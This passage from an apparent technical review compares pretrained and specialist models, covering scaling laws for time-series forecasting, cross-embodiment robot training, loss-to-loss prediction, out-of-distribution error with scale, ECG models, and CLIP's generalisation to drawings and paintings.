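To test the formula, Dai and colleagues refitted it without the five Toto 2.0 models, using the other 16, and predicted how Toto's error falls with size. Averaged over forecast lengths, the predictions were off by 1.09% with 2,048 readings and 1.50% with 4,096. For single combinations of model, input length and forecast length, they were off by 11.53%. A version of the formula that ignored model size was off by 11.84%, so the size term adds very little to individual predictions. The errors on the averaged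 curves are small partly because those curves are fairly flat.

### When a specialist forecasts better

The formula covers only pretrained models, so it can't be used to predict when a full-shot model would beat them. Dai and colleagues studied that question in separate experiments. One compared the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 with two specialist models, DLinear (a linear model) and PatchTST (a transformer). The table shows relative errors on the same 23 tasks, averaged over two amounts of training history.

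| Model | 96 readings in the input | 512 readings in the input |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, trained on the target | 1.041 | 0.886 |
| PatchTST, trained on the target | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 1.043 | 0.804 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned on the target | 0.826 | 0.749 |

Zero-shot TimesFM did worse than the seasonal baseline and much worse than PatchTST when given a short input, but it beat both specialists when given a longer one. Fine-tuned TimesFM did best at both lengths, and input length affected its performance much less.

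Dai and colleagues explain the pattern by separating the state of a series from the rule it follows. Suppose each value is φ times the previous one plus noise, so the best forecast is φ times the latest value. A specialist model has an estimate of φ stored in its parameters and can forecast from the latest value alone, whereas a zero-shot model has to estimate φ from each input. If φ is 0.3, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.10 with 96 readings and 0.04 with 512.

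One test of whether a model learns a series' rule from its input used invented series that had the same last 96 readings but followed opposite rules, so only the older readings could tell the rules apart. On one type of series, TimesFM's relative error fell from 0.32 to 0.13 when the input grew from 96 readings to 2,048, so the model was learning the rule from the input. It did so imperfectly, since a predictor that knew the two candidate rules was almost exact with 512 readings.

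When specialist models trained on the same history that the pretrained models received as input, the average pretrained model outperformed the specialists at every length from 1,024 to 8,192 readings, although one specialist, PatchTST, came closer as the history grew. The specialists were at a disadvantage because they took only 96 readings as input for each forecast. A specialist therefore makes most sense when the training record is long but each forecast has to use a short input. Even then, fine-tuning a pretrained model may be better.

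### Robots in a common format

Forecasting models all output the next values of a series, but robots differ in their joints, cameras and control signals. Robotics researchers call a robot's physical form its embodiment, and cross-embodiment training means training a model on data from robots with different embodiments.

Most of this work starts from *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with over a million recorded movements. The experiments used nine kinds of robot arm. Each model received camera images and a written instruction, then predicted seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. Dividing each number's range into 256 bins turned a movement into a short string of tokens. O'Neill and colleagues didn't align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same tokens could produce very different movements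 on different robots.

RT-1-X, a model with 35 million parameters, was trained on the whole mixture of datasets and compared with each laboratory's own method. At laboratories with small datasets, it outperformed the local method in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was 50% higher. On two large datasets, Bridge and Google's own, it did worse than RT-1, which has the same architecture but was trained on only one dataset.

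| Test | RT-1 (one dataset) | RT-1-X (mixture) | RT-2-X (mixture, 55 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks, at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the small model lacked the capacity to learn from so many robots. The success of the much larger RT-2-X supports this, but RT-2-X also trained on images and text from the web, so capacity isn't the only difference between the two models.

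A better comparison for the large model, RT-2-X, is RT-2, which has the same size and web training but was trained on robot data only from Google's robot. The two did about equally well with unfamiliar objects and settings, at 61% for RT-2-X and 62% for RT-2. But on skills that the Bridge dataset demonstrates with a different arm, the Google robot succeeded 75.8% of the time with RT-2-X and 27.3% with RT-2. Without Bridge in its training data, RT-2-X scored 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on Bridge.

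Pretraining on web data made an even larger difference. A 5-billion-parameter version scored 0% on these skills when it was trained on the robot mixture from scratch, and 48.7% when it started from a model pretrained on web images and text.

### Adding more robots can hurt

Later studies don't agree that a broader mixture is better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, added data sources one group at a time, starting with high-quality parts of the Open X-Embodiment data. They then fine-tuned each model on two simulated benchmarks, using five demonstrations per task for LIBERO and 50 for RoboCasa. The first column of results is for models whose vision and language part stayed fixed during fine-tuning.

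| Robot data in pretraining | LIBERO, part of the model fixed | LIBERO, whole model fine-tuned | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 81.9% | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 77.3% | 86.4% | 54.7% |
| + other real robots | 73.8% | 84.0% | 48.8% |
| + simulated robots | 72.1% | 83.7% | 49.6% |
| + data recorded as joint angles | 75.1% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

Pretraining on any of the mixtures beat no robot pretraining, but the narrowest mixture scored best in all three columns. Adding the simulated data also lowered scores on three of four tasks in tests on a real robot arm, where the operator didn't know which model was running.

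Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to interference, but their design may not be able to show that. The pretraining schedule they describe has 240,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 61 million examples, while the full mixture contains about 180 million. If every mixture had the same schedule, adding sources reduced the number of Open X-Embodiment examples used in training, and that reduction alone could explain the decline.

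Some data sources are less useful than others. In *HEX* (2026), adding one dataset to the pretraining mixture cut a humanoid robot's success on a long task from 80.0% to 46.7%, while adding a different dataset kept performance high. The percentages would fit 15 trials each, in which case successes fell from 12 to 7 and the size of the drop is very uncertain. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that mixing data from different robots helped four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, but harmed two-legged ones when much of the data showed poor performance.

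### How much depends on the format

Whether mixing helps can depend on how researchers express movement commands. A command can refer to fixed directions in the room or to the gripper's current position and angle. Wang and colleagues found that pretraining on their full mixture slightly lowered the LIBERO score of the fully fine-tuned models when commands used room coordinates, but raised it by more than two points when they used gripper coordinates. In gripper coordinates, reaching towards a cup takes similar commands on two robots, even if they stand on opposite sides of the table.

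Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this idea further in *EgoX*. Their model has separate input and output modules for each robot's wrists, fingers and other parts, all connected to one shared transformer. They pretrained it on demonstrations by people, real robots and simulated robots, leaving out the target robot's demonstrations of the target task. Then they fine-tuned it on the omitted demonstrations and compared it with the same model trained only on those. This comparison adds pretraining data while keeping the architecture the same, so it is much cleaner than most comparisons in either field.

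Across 13 pairs of tasks and robots, pretraining raised the average progress score from 0.63 to 0.80 out of 1. In out-of-distribution tests, with new objects, positions or scenes, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.77. Judging by these two averages, the gain in familiar conditions was smaller, from roughly 0.68 to 0.82. Broader mixtures gave larger average gains, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' results.

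The test conditions were new for the target robot, but Niu and colleagues note that demonstrations by other robots may have included similar ones. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on similar conditions with other robots, just as RT-2-X's training data included the Bridge skills.

Niu and colleagues also tried a coarser model, which merged each robot's body measurements into one input module and all its movements into one output module. Pretraining this version on the same data made it worse on three of four tasks, and on one of them its score fell to zero. That task begins with walking, and the walking command makes up only 3 of the 51 numbers the model outputs. They suggest that a separate module for this command may have protected it.

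### Robots missing from training

O'Neill and colleagues didn't test their models on new robots. In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in a controlled simulation. They took 200 demonstrations of each of five tasks, all performed by a Franka arm, and edited the images to show up to four other arms making the same gripper movements. This changed the robot but kept the task and scene the same.

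Policies (models that control a robot) trained only on the edited images of one arm succeeded on that arm 26% to 65% of the time, depending on the arm. Adding the original Franka demonstrations to the training data raised these rates by 9 to 19 percentage points. Adding data from the other three arms as well made little difference to success on that arm.

Training on a variety of arms mattered much more when the test arm was absent from training. Policies trained on the Franka alone did poorly. Policies trained on the Franka and on images edited to show three other arms did substantially better on the held-out arm, in many cases nearly as well as policies trained on edited images of that arm. On a real robot, two large pretrained policies fine-tuned on images edited to show nine robots reached success rates of 75% and 82% with a gripper absent from their training data.

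Ji and colleagues made the transfer fairly easy, because all the arms could do each task with the same gripper movements. The policy mainly had to learn to ignore what the arm looked like. *H-Zero* (2025) found a similar benefit for walking, where robots' bodies differ in more than appearance. Policies trained on more kinds of robot did better on kinds they hadn't seen.

It also helps if the training data shows how the robots correspond. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) collected demonstrations in which different robots did matching tasks in similar surroundings. Training on these demonstrations gave success rates 19% higher in simulation and 22.5% higher on real robots than training on large pooled datasets.

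Data from the target robot is still more useful than data from another robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), 400 demonstrations of clearing a table with one arm improved the performance of a second arm, but less than demonstrations with the second arm did.

### Comparing the two fields with text

Normalisation gives forecasting datasets a common format with almost no effort. In robotics, a common format takes careful engineering, and a poor one can make mixed-dataset training reduce performance instead of improving it. The fields also differ in how much target data they have. A forecaster usually has thousands of past readings of the series it has to predict and can use them without any training. Robot demonstrations take human labour, so a specialist model may have only 5 to 200 per task, which makes it easier to beat. Robot models can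 be much larger than forecasters, up to 55 billion parameters against 2.5 billion here, but the largest ones get much of their ability from web data.

Text is closer in format to forecasting data than to robot data, since every document is a string of tokens from the same vocabulary. When text domains differ in format, as languages with different scripts do, there is more interference and the results look similar to those for robots. The failure of RT-1-X on large datasets also fits the multilingual results, in which small models lost the most from mixing and languages with plenty of text gained the least. Limited capacity is a more convincing explanation because the same pattern appears in such different data.

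The sizes of these effects don't carry over to language models. A robot that misses a cup by two centimetres may fail the whole task, so a small change in prediction error can cause a large change in success rate, and a five-point drop in success rate can't be converted into a loss per token. The input length at which TimesFM starts to outperform a specialist model is also specific to forecasting, because 96 readings may reveal little about the rule behind a series, while 96 words are usually enough to identify the language and subject of a text.

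## How error outside the training distribution changes with scale

Most comparisons between specialist and mixed models use only one or two model sizes. A developer planning a much larger training run also needs to know whether error on unseen domains will fall along with error on the training domains. Loss on the training domains nearly always falls with scale, but loss on unseen domains falls less reliably.

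Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 in-distribution and 4.0 on an unseen domain, and a larger model trained on the same kind of data gets the first number down to 2.5. These invented results show what could happen to the second:

| Pattern | OOD loss of the larger model | Gap between the two losses |
|---|---|---|
| The losses fall in parallel | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| The gap closes | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| OOD loss levels off | 4.0 | 1.5 |
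| OOD loss rises | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Whether the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is closing can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the in-distribution loss fell from 3.0 to 2.5 and the OOD loss from 4.0 to 3.33, the difference would shrink from 1.0 to 0.83, but the OOD loss would still be a third higher. On the logarithmic graphs common in scaling studies, two losses that keep the same ratio look parallel.

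In early results with text, models mostly improved in parallel on data inside and outside the training distribution. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that switching to a different kind of text added a roughly constant amount to the loss, however good the model was. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues trained English-to-German translation models on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs and tested them on web pages, news, patents and Wikipedia. As the training data grew, the loss on most of these test sets fell with a similar exponent, so out-of-distribution loss was close to a linear function of in-distribution loss. They had no explanation for the similarity.

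### A law that links two losses

An ordinary scaling law predicts loss from model size and data. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, instead predict a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another:

L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on the kind of data the model trained on, and L_y is the loss on a second, different dataset. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model could reach on each dataset with unlimited size and unlimited data from the training source. E_y is therefore usually higher than the loss of an ideal model trained on the second dataset. K and κ are constants found by fitting the formula to trained models.

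The following example uses the invented values E_x = 1.8, E_y = 2.4 and K = 1.2. The last three columns give L_y for different values of κ.

| L_x | L_x − E_x | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.80 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 4.80 | 7.20 |
| 2.80 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2.30 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| 2.05 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.48 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

When κ is 1, OOD loss falls linearly with in-distribution loss, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6. If K were also 1, the gap would stay at 0.6. When κ is 2, OOD loss falls steeply at first, then levels off while in-distribution loss is still falling. When κ is 0.5, OOD loss falls more and more steeply as in-distribution loss decreases. In all three cases, OOD loss falls no lower than 2.4. As long as K and κ are positive, the formula cannot produce an OOD loss that rises while in-distribution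 loss falls.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on six datasets that ranged from English web pages to pure code. They then tested the models on the other datasets. Many of the curves relating error on the training dataset to error on another dataset were close to straight lines. The clearest exceptions came from models trained on little or no code and tested on code. As these models got better at predicting English, their predictions of code eventually almost stopped improving.

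The estimated floors were often well above the loss that direct training on the target could reach. This was true even for SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, two broad mixtures that look fairly similar. If the floors are right, no amount of scale makes up for leaving a domain out of the mixture. But the floors are extrapolations to unlimited model size, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that errors in estimating them explain many of the cases where their fits fail.

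On multiple-choice benchmarks, κ was usually below 1. Performance was measured by the loss on the correct answer, not by how often the model chose it. A proposed explanation is that such questions resemble rare parts of the training data, which only larger or longer-trained models learn.

They also tested whether the approach could predict how a larger model would perform when trained on a new dataset. They used a 3.3-billion-parameter model and a few small models trained on one dataset, along with eight small models trained on the new dataset, to predict the benchmark loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new data. The average error was 1.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and 10.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A scaling law fitted only to the eight small models was off by 2.1% and 16.8%.

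### Which curve a model is on

Those models all shared one architecture and training method. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examines what shifts the curve itself. It uses over 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different points in training. Each set-up supplied 200 to 800 of them, so there were far fewer independent training runs than checkpoints.

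Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size, context length (how much text it can read at once) or optimiser settings barely moved it. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, also made little difference. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens. Validation loss is averaged over five collections of general text, and benchmark loss over five sets of questions.

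| Training data | Architecture | Validation loss | Benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74. The largest difference between architectures trained on the same data is 0.16. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss but do much worse on the benchmarks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

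Five sixths of the 0.74 comes from one benchmark, MMLU, on which the two Llama models had losses of 2.24 and 5.33. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Changing the training data can therefore put a model on a better curve for one task and a worse curve for another.

Increasing scale moves a model along an error curve determined by its training data. If an English-only model predicts code badly, its developer can use more compute to bring the error closer to a high floor, or add code to the training mixture to change that floor.

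*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) supports using small proxy models to choose training data. Across different choices of training data, the test losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. The strength of the correlation depended on the test set and the size of the small model. Small models could be very poor proxies when the data includes material they learn little from, such as the invented biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

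Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, but excluded the Adam runs because they generally did not converge. Their finding about optimisers is therefore only that the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay made little difference. Some public models departed from the expected curves, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them.

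### Forecasting on unseen datasets

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same model on held-out data from its training sources and on separate datasets. In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024), Yao, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 39 datasets from seven domains, containing 17 billion readings in total. When they reduced the amount of data, they kept its diversity similar.

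They used two main measures. The first was the negative log-likelihood, which is the same kind of penalty as the loss of a language model and scores the whole range of outcomes that the model considers possible. The second was the average percentage error of the forecast values. Both fell roughly as power laws, but at different rates:

| What increases | Negative log-likelihood | Percentage error |
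|---|---|---|
| Model size | Falls at similar rates in-distribution and OOD | Falls faster OOD |
| Compute | Falls at similar rates in-distribution and OOD | Falls faster OOD |
| Amount of data | Falls faster in-distribution | Falls faster OOD |

Doubling the data reduced the percentage error to about 90% of its previous value on unseen datasets and 97% on in-distribution data. At those rates, ten times the data would cut the error by 30% on unseen datasets and 10% in-distribution. The same increase would widen the gap between the two if performance were measured by likelihood.

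Small models can still forecast unseen data poorly, even when error on that data falls faster with scale. Yao and colleagues compared their pretrained models with exponential smoothing, a classical method that forecasts from past values of the series and gives recent ones more weight. The pretrained models consistently beat it on in-distribution data, but they needed at least 3 million parameters to beat it on unseen data.

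Performance on individual datasets also sometimes improved abruptly with model size. Models with 10,000 and 1 million parameters missed the repeating pattern in daily US births, while a model with 10 million reproduced it. Yao and colleagues found similar jumps on two other datasets, though one of these, Australian electricity demand, also appears in their list of training data.

Architecture mattered more for time series than for text. Moirai and Chronos did better in-distribution than plain transformers trained on the same data, but this advantage did not carry over to unseen datasets. On unseen data, Moirai was ahead at small sizes but fell behind as the models grew. A design feature that helps on the training series may not help on others, and a developer who checked only in-distribution error would not notice.

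### Separate laws for heart recordings

Results on medical recordings were less encouraging. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained over 120 models, with between 20,000 and 200 million parameters, on CODE, a collection of 2.3 million electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some models were transformers and others were ResNets, which detect local patterns in a signal. Supervised models learned to predict six diagnostic labels, and self-supervised models learned from the recordings alone.

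The team fitted the basic scaling law separately to in-distribution loss and to the loss on each of 11 OOD tests. A larger exponent means the excess loss falls faster. For supervised models on CODE itself, transformers had an exponent of 0.943 for model size and 0.129 for data, while ResNets had 0.912 and 0.39. The next table compares the transformer's exponents on CODE with its exponents on three of the OOD tests. The last two columns show how much of the corresponding term in the scaling law remains after a tenfold increase.

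| Test for the supervised transformer | Size exponent | Data exponent | Left after 10 times the size | Left after 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE (in-distribution) | 0.943 | 0.129 | 11% | 74% |
| Heart rhythm, PTB-XL dataset | 0.703 | 0.024 | 20% | 95% |
| Arrhythmias, CSN dataset | 0.349 | 0.013 | 45% | 97% |
| Risk of death, MIMIC dataset | 0.028 | 0.011 | 94% | 97% |

Extra data of the same kind hardly helped on any of the out-of-distribution tests. A larger model helped with heart rhythms, which are close to the six training labels, but not with predicting death. Self-supervised training did better on some unfamiliar tasks. For detecting structural heart disease, the transformer's data exponent was 0.366 with self-supervised training and 0.004 with supervised training. A model trained to predict only six labels probably learns little about a recording that doesn't help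 to predict them.

Li and colleagues also fitted the loss-to-loss law. The average κ over the 11 tests was well below 1 for every kind of model:

| Model | Average κ | Fall in excess OOD loss when excess in-distribution loss halves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, supervised | 0.128 | 8% |
| ResNet, supervised | 0.133 | 9% |
| Transformer, self-supervised | 0.466 | 28% |
| ResNet, self-supervised | 0.270 | 17% |

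These averages are rough. One test, with a κ of 1.628, raises the average for self-supervised transformers, which would otherwise be 0.35. Eight of the 44 fitted values are exactly 0.050, which suggests that the fitting program hit a lower limit. The two training methods also have different in-distribution losses, so halving one loss is not equivalent to halving the other.

For each OOD test, the team kept the pretrained model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output using labelled examples from the target dataset, so these tests were not zero-shot either. The results show how useful the model's internal representation is for a new task, not how well the model would do on that task unaided.

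Architecture mattered here too. The average OOD exponent for model size was 1.3 times as large for ResNets as for transformers under supervised training, and 2.5 times as large under self-supervised training. One possible reason for the contrast with text is that the ECG models had less data. They could go through the same recordings about 90 times, and an architecture's built-in assumptions tend to matter more when fresh data is scarce.

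### Why the measure can change the answer

Percentage error divides by the true value, so even a small error can be a large percentage when that value is close to zero. Suppose a model forecasts 0.6 when the true value is 0.1, and 110 when the true value is 100. The errors are 500% and 10%, with an average of 255%. If a larger model changes the first forecast to 0.3 and leaves the second alone, the average drops to 105%. Forecasts on an unseen dataset with many values near zero could therefore seem to improve greatly with scale when they have changed only slightly.

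A model's percentage error on unfamiliar series can improve while its likelihood gets worse. This can happen when the model becomes more accurate but also too confident, because likelihood heavily penalises forecasts when the true value falls outside the range to which the model gave high probability. Percentage error would probably matter more to someone ordering stock, and likelihood to someone estimating the risk of a power cut.

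A language model's error is usually measured by loss or accuracy. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that loss depends on the probability of the correct token, not on how that token ranks against the others. If its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of a wrong token rises from 0.35 to 0.45, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but a model that always picks the most probable token still gets the answer wrong.

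Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a κ below 1 as increasing returns, while Li and colleagues describe it as diminishing returns. Both descriptions can fit the same exponent, because returns can be measured in absolute or proportional terms. In the invented example with κ = 0.5, reducing L_x from 2.80 to 2.30 lowers OOD loss by 0.35, and a further reduction half as large lowers it by 0.25, so the return per unit of reduction in L_x increases. But each step halves the excess in-distribution loss and cuts the excess OOD loss by only 29%. The proportional figure is the better guide to what more compute will achieve, because reducing L_x by a fixed amount gets harder as a model improves.

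### When OOD error rises

Sometimes OOD error gets worse with scale by any reasonable measure. One of the ECG tests asked for labels that describe the shape of the waveform. The supervised transformers' best loss on this test was as follows:

| Parameters | Loss on waveform labels |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1944 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.1840 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.1814 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.1876 |
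| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.2054 |

The largest models had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) error than the smallest. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that all their scaling exponents were positive and conclude that OOD performance improves with scale. Their formula only allows exponents of zero or more, so no fit could have shown error increasing with scale.

They found that the supervised transformers' in-distribution performance also declined above about 10 million parameters, and attribute this to overfitting on limited data. Overfitting may also contribute to the waveform test result, but it is not a full explanation, because the largest of these models had the lowest loss on most other OOD tests. Larger models also passed more numbers to the simple classifier, which could then overfit its own training examples.

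*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, a smaller model was significantly more accurate out-of-distribution than one 5.5 times as large. The suggested cause is again overfitting. Larger models did better on satellite images and online comments.

More training data can also make a model worse on shifted data while improving it in-distribution. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found this for neural networks on several of its eight datasets, which had up to about ten million training examples. These networks make predictions from tables, such as customer records, but the mechanism could apply to sequence models too.

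This happened when the researchers used in-distribution validation data to choose which version of the network to keep. A network can score well on such data by using any pattern that holds in the training source, including patterns that fail elsewhere, and more examples let it learn these patterns more precisely. The source of the validation data mattered more as the training set grew. A developer who expects a particular shift should therefore set aside some data with that shift for choosing between models.

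Increasing the training data can improve out-of-distribution robustness more than ordinary performance. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports this result for models that search for relevant documents by comparing embeddings.

### Benchmarks that follow no simple law

The loss-to-loss results for language models look regular partly because they measure loss. Developers usually care whether the model answers correctly, which changes much less regularly with scale. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They could predict the error of larger runs from experiments that used 20 times less compute, but only when they averaged the error over many tasks.

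Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined those results task by task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely followed a linear law after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

The choice of validation data could reverse a comparison between training sets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the ranking of models trained on C4 and RedPajama reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured validation loss on code instead of web text. On HellaSwag, the two training sets gave the same curve with web text as validation data, but C4 looked much better with code. This is probably because RedPajama contains plenty of code, so a model trained on C4 has to be very good in general to reach the same loss on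 code, and therefore also does better on HellaSwag. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' main conclusion, that training data moves the curve, still holds, but which dataset has the better curve may depend on the loss used for comparison.

The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and shouldn't be taken as the general rate. CommonsenseQA, a task whose trend had changed direction in those experiments, improved smoothly in a second set of models. The two studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

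Loss on the correct answer would probably have been more regular than accuracy. In a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a Mamba model's loss followed the scaling law on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but the model never did better than guessing, so the regularity is of little use to someone who needs correct answers.

Irregular results can sometimes be predicted. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The method needs earlier accuracy on the same task, so it doesn't help with untested tasks.

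### Predicting a new kind of shift

The same limit applies to every fitted curve, because K, κ and E_y are specific to one combination of training and test data. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) finds that laws fitted to one translation dataset have the right general shape for another but don't match its losses. A model's curve for news is therefore weak evidence about its curve for medical notes, and a curve for ordinary electricity demand is a poor guide to forecasting error during a pandemic.

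The floor can be hard to determine even with some results from the new domain. For example, two hypothetical test domains could both have E_x = 1.8. The first has K = 1.2, κ = 1 and E_y = 2.4. The second has K = 0.6, κ = 1.585 and E_y = 3.0.

| L_x | Loss on the first domain | Loss on the second domain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 3.30 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| 2.80 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
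| 2.05 | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| 1.80 | 2.40 | 3.00 |

Someone who had only trained models with an L_x of 2.80 or more would see differences of at most 0.06, which noise could easily hide. Yet further scaling can still reduce error by 1.2 on the first domain, but by only 0.6 on the second.

A smooth curve of error against scale looks the same whether the model has learned something general or its training data included similar cases. In the second case, the curve would not predict error on a shift that the data didn't cover. Fitting a new curve requires testing several models on examples of that shift, so the method can't be used for shifts that nobody has anticipated.

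## Whether broad data teaches models to generalise or covers the test cases

Scaling curves can't show whether a model has learned something general or benefits from coverage, meaning that its training mixture already contained data much like the test data. If broad training teaches something general, it should help even in a domain for which nobody has collected data, whereas if it works through coverage, developers need data from every domain they care about.

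Experiments with invented functions give some support to both explanations. Small transformers failed on sums of two familiar functions but succeeded on a region of linear functions absent from training. To run this kind of test with web data, researchers first have to find and remove the examples that resemble the test cases.

### Removing the test-like data

The basic design is to remove everything that resembles the test from a broad collection, train a new model on what remains, and compare it with a model trained on an equal amount of the full collection. It also helps to have a model trained on narrow data, which shows how much breadth contributed in the first place. With invented accuracies, the two explanations predict the following:

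| Training data | Accuracy if breadth works through coverage | Accuracy if breadth teaches something general |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30% | 30% |
| Broad | 70% | 70% |
| Broad, without test-like data | 30% | 70% |

Real results can fall anywhere in between. If accuracy were 40% after the removal, 10 of the 40 points gained from breadth would remain.

The best-known use of this design is on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, and it does remarkably well on drawings and paintings. Its accuracy figures can't be applied to language models, because it doesn't predict the next element of a sequence. But the design works whatever a model predicts, and CLIP, like a language model, learns from a web collection too large to inspect by hand. Images are also easier to sort than text, because most people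 can tell a photograph from a drawing at a glance.

### Photographs and drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, started from about 200 million web images. Some of the team had previously removed near-copies of the test images from this collection and found that CLIP still generalised well. This was weaker evidence against coverage than it seemed, because at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or over 11 million, were still "renditions", such as drawings and paintings. Removing the copy of one zebra sketch still leaves many other sketches for a model to learn from.

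This time the team removed the whole domain. An annotator sorted 19,000 images mainly by texture, counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. The team trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough to be right 98% of the time on validation images. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and the team left out the rest as ambiguous. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images from the wrong domain.

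Each model in the table trained on about 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with 13 million of them, but almost equally accurate on natural images. Fewer than 13 million may be enough, since the random sample contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions (8% to 14%) and did nearly as well, though its many ambiguous images may have helped. Using more natural images didn't close the gap. On most rendition tests, the natural-only models were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples, whether the training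 sets had 4 million images or 57 million.

Effective robustness allows a fairer comparison with narrow training. It measures how much better a model does on a shifted test than models with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs usually do. By this measure, the natural-only CLIP models fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection with hardly any renditions. So most of CLIP's advantage on renditions from broad data came from the data's coverage of renditions.

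The team also varied the mixing ratio, with the total dataset size fixed, to find the best overall accuracy on both domains. The paper's text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Both ranges include an even split. The best range was similar at every dataset size tested.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the objects shown in the two collections. The renditions may therefore have added new kinds of object as well as a new style, which would exaggerate the effect of style. Mislabelled images could instead have made the effect look smaller. If 2% of the natural images were mislabelled, that would be about a million images, and any renditions among them would have helped the natural-only model.

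### Combining sources of images

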